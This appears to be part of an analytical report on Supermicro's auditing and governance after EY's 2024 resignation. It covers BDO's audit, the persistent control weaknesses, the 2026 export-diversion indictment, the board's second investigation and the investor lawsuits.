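Supermicro had no auditor for 25 days, until its audit committee engaged BDO USA on 18 November 2024. Supermicro (2024) described BDO's network as one of the world's top five accounting networks, but BDO is not one of the Big Four. EY had said it could no longer rely on the audit committee, and BDO knew this because EY's objections were public. US auditing standards also require an incoming auditor to ask its predecessor, with the client's permission, about management's integrity and the reasons for the change, and these conversations are confidential.

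Supermicro sent Nasdaq its plan for filing the late reports, and on 6 December Nasdaq gave it until 25 February 2025, the latest date it could allow. By then the company owed its annual report and its reports for the September and December quarters. It filed all three on the last day, and Nasdaq's staff confirmed that it was back in compliance, as Supermicro (2025) announced.

In one of those filings, Supermicro attributed the delay to EY's concerns and resignation. The resignation added months to the delay, but the Form 10-K was already late when EY left. In August 2024, Supermicro had told investors that it needed more time to assess its own controls.

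### BDO's audit of fiscal year 2024

In BDO's opinion, Supermicro's accounts for fiscal year 2024 presented its finances fairly in all material respects, but its internal control over financial reporting was not effective on 30 June 2024.

BDO, unlike EY, finished its audit, and its clean opinion is the best public evidence that the accounts were right. But Liang was still chief executive and Weigand was still finance chief, so BDO accepted assurances from the managers EY had declined to rely on. BDO did have some advantages that EY had lacked in October 2024. The special committee had finished its investigation, and Supermicro had withheld information about its former finance chief's consulting contract from EY, not from BDO.

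BDO completed the audit in 99 days, though its late appointment made some of the work harder. Supermicro held $4.3 billion of inventory on 30 June 2024, about 44 percent of its assets, and BDO could not have observed a count that day. An auditor in this position usually observes a later count and works back to the year-end using records of goods received and shipped. This method is acceptable, but it relies more on those records than a year-end count does.

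Auditors can also give a clean opinion on accounts that contain errors too small to matter to investors. They often set the threshold at around 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which for Supermicro would have been roughly $60 million. A few sales booked a week early could fall below it.

### Why the results changed without a restatement

Supermicro announced in February 2025 that it had not restated any accounts, but its fiscal 2024 results differed from those it had published in August 2024.

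| | Announced in August 2024 | Filed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, full year | $14.94 billion | $14.99 billion |
| Net income, full year | $1.21 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Net income, final quarter | $353 million | about $297 million |

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already filed. Supermicro's August figures were unaudited and came from an earnings announcement, and it had not yet filed accounts for the full year. Its filed accounts for the first three quarters did not change, so the whole reduction in profit fell in the final quarter.

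Net income was less than 5 percent below the figure Supermicro first announced for the year, but about 16 percent below it for the final quarter. Sales for the year were slightly higher than first announced, so costs and taxes together must have been about $100 million higher. Some change of this kind is normal when accounts are late, because a company must include new evidence about conditions at the year-end, such as a later discovery that goods were worth less than they cost. The increase in sales is not what an audit would be expected to produce if Supermicro had inflated its sales in the way Hindenburg alleged.

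The three unchanged quarters matter more for judging EY's resignation, because they are the ones EY would have reviewed.

### The recovery in the share price

The shares closed at $51.11 on 26 February 2025, the day after the filings. That was 4 percent above their $49.12 close before the resignation became public, so the stock had recovered the whole loss in four months.

The risk of a second delisting had just disappeared, which explains much of the recovery. Supermicro had also forecast on 11 February that its sales would reach $40 billion in fiscal year 2026, more than two and a half times its sales in fiscal year 2024. The share price is therefore a poor guide to whether investors had come to think EY was wrong.

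### The control weaknesses that remained

BDO gave the same pair of opinions for fiscal year 2025. When Supermicro disclosed in August 2025 that its control weaknesses persisted, its shares fell by more than 5 percent, according to Invezz's *Super Micro shares slide 5% on internal control weakness disclosure*. Investors had reacted far more strongly when EY resigned without giving an opinion.

The weaknesses were still there on 31 March 2026, more than a year after Supermicro first reported them. The repairs that CFO Dive listed indicate where the problems lay:

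- Supermicro was improving its enterprise resource planning system, the software that a company uses to track orders, stock and payments.
- Its accounting staff were to use checklists to improve accuracy.
- It was adding controls to the process of closing the books, including controls over transactions with related parties.

The last of these relates to an old concern, Supermicro's purchases from related parties. In the September 2024 quarter, it bought $240 million of goods and services from them, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Weak controls over such purchases make it harder for the company to show that it has identified and recorded every deal, but they do not mean that the prices were unfair.

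Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 June, three months after that report. Supermicro had to repair the controls and show that they worked, which often takes several months. Any material weakness remaining at year-end would mean a third adverse opinion.

Outdated software and missing checklists are less serious than untrustworthy managers, and BDO worked around them. But these weaknesses persisted, which counts against Supermicro's claims from 2020 onward that it had fixed its control problems.

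### The export case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro. One was Liaw, who had left during the earlier accounting investigation and later returned to the board. The others were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the three allegedly evaded this rule. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped many of them through Taiwan to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.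 False documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for Supermicro's compliance staff to inspect in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. The defendants allegedly later used some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number labels.

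The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a widely quoted figure that covers all its purchases. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth was diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* reported that Sun has pleaded guilty. ServerNews' Russian-language *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026) lists four counts: conspiring to evade export controls, smuggling, defrauding the US government and obstructing justice. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that no scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw did. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

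Supermicro is not a defendant, and Liang has called it a victim. The charges lend this some support, since prosecutors allege that the three deceived the company's compliance staff. But one of the three was a director and co-founder of the company.

Supermicro's shares fell 33.3 percent to $20.53 on 20 March 2026, according to Saxena White's *Super Micro Computer, Inc*. That was a slightly larger percentage fall than on the day the company disclosed EY's resignation.

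### What the export charges mean for EY's resignation

The charges concern exports, not false accounts. If a customer receives and pays for servers, the seller may record the revenue correctly even if the customer then exports them illegally. The seller could still face fines or lose business, and it might have to disclose those risks in its accounts.

The dates overlap only partly with EY's audit. According to Gerut, prosecutors say the operation was fully under way five months after Liaw rejoined the board, or around May 2024. That was near the end of the fiscal year EY was auditing and a few months before the special committee's export review. But the shipments worth $510 million left for China about six months after EY resigned, and neither EY nor the committee could have examined them.

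Nothing public shows that EY knew of the alleged scheme, so presenting the charges as the reason it left would be hindsight. EY had raised 11 export transactions, but Supermicro has not disclosed whether any involved the Southeast Asian company. However, the indictment adds weight to EY's general doubts about the board, because Liaw sat on it throughout.

### The second board investigation

Supermicro's board began another investigation in April 2026. Two independent directors led it: Scott Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. They used the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in forensic accountants from AlixPartners.

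Of the two leaders, Angel had joined the board after EY resigned, but Liu had served in 2024 on the audit committee whose representations EY rejected. A company hoping to settle doubts about its directors could have chosen someone other than Liu, though the choice does not discredit the lawyers' work.

Supermicro (2026) published the results on 20 August. The investigators reviewed the sales in the indictment and a selection of restricted-product sales to other customers. They found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme. They also did not find that Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places, or that possible diversion made its past accounts unreliable.

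These findings are narrow. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who had already left, and "directly" excludes sales through an intermediary, which is how prosecutors say the servers reached China. The finding on the accounts covers only the effect of possible diversion, not the wider questions about sales and controls that Hindenburg and EY had raised.

The company also dismissed or otherwise disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It did not say how many, or what they had done. Liaw had been in charge of business development. The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations for tighter export compliance but, as in 2024, Supermicro published only a summary.

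### The subpoenas and the new finance chief

Several authorities were still investigating. In June 2026 a federal grand jury in New York subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about Liaw and the other defendants. Gerut reported in October that the subpoena also covered the company's compliance program and internal controls. In an export case, "internal controls" may refer only to the checks on who receives the servers, so the term does not necessarily link the subpoena to EY's concerns.

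The SEC requested documents about customers, including the one in the indictment, and the Commerce Department's export enforcement agency also made inquiries. In July, authorities in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company. In its August announcement, Supermicro said that government investigations were continuing but did not mention the grand jury subpoena or the detentions.

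These inquiries are separate from the accounting inquiry The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024. Supermicro disclosed in February 2025 that it had received subpoenas from the Justice Department and the SEC after Hindenburg's report. No charges or settlement over the fiscal year 2024 accounts are known to have followed. Such investigations can take years, as the earlier one did, and the agencies often close them without an announcement.

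Mark Long, a former finance chief of the storage company Western Digital, replaced Weigand on 14 October 2026, almost two years after the special committee called for a new finance chief.

### The investors' suits

Lawyers for investors have used EY's resignation in two kinds of case. Some suits filed in 2026 concern exports. One of them, *Chung v. Super Micro*, treats the resignation as an early, partial disclosure of the truth, according to Particle News' *Super Micro hit with new securities suit* (2026). This argument is difficult because the published parts of EY's letter do not mention exports. In another dispute, shareholders argue that a former chief growth officer must have known of the sales to China, as Morales reported in November in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew* (2026). The allegation comes from a civil suit, and prosecutors did not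 name this executive among the three defendants in March.

The main case about the accounts began in 2024, and Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in northern California is hearing it. The plaintiffs represent people who bought Supermicro securities between 3 November 2020 and 30 October 2024, the day the resignation became public. They accuse the company, Liang and other executives of fraud, arguing that Supermicro repeatedly told investors it had fixed its controls when it had not. They cite the resignation as evidence that these assurances were false, and the fall in the share price that followed as the loss investors suffered when they learned the truth.

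The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the resignation more strongly than the record allows. Supermicro's filing shows only that EY had raised questions about the company's commitment to integrity, but BLB&G's *In re Super Micro Computer, Inc. Securities Litigation* says EY had "grave concerns" about the executives' commitment. The lawyers also argue that the weaknesses Supermicro reported in 2025 prove its earlier assurances false. The weaknesses are real, but a weakness present in June 2024 may have arisen after 2020, especially at a company growing so quickly.

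Davila dismissed the complaint on 30 September 2026 but allowed the investors to amend it. He found the allegations too vague, according to Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations*. In such suits, US law requires investors to identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. They must also give facts that support a strong inference that the speaker knew it was false or was deliberately reckless.

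EY's published words do little to meet those requirements, because EY did not identify a false sale or name an executive who had lied. The price fall may also not be enough to show that fraud caused the investors' loss. In *Loos v. Immersion* (2014), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Davila held that news of an internal investigation does not show this on its own, since the market may be reacting only to the risk of fraud. Supermicro can argue that an auditor's resignation is similar, particularly as BDO later approved the accounts. The investors can reply that EY's loss of trust, unlike the start of an investigation, was a conclusion.

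At this stage of a case, a judge decides only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so the dismissal did not settle whether the accounts were accurate or whether EY was right to leave. The investors filed a new complaint on 28 October 2026.
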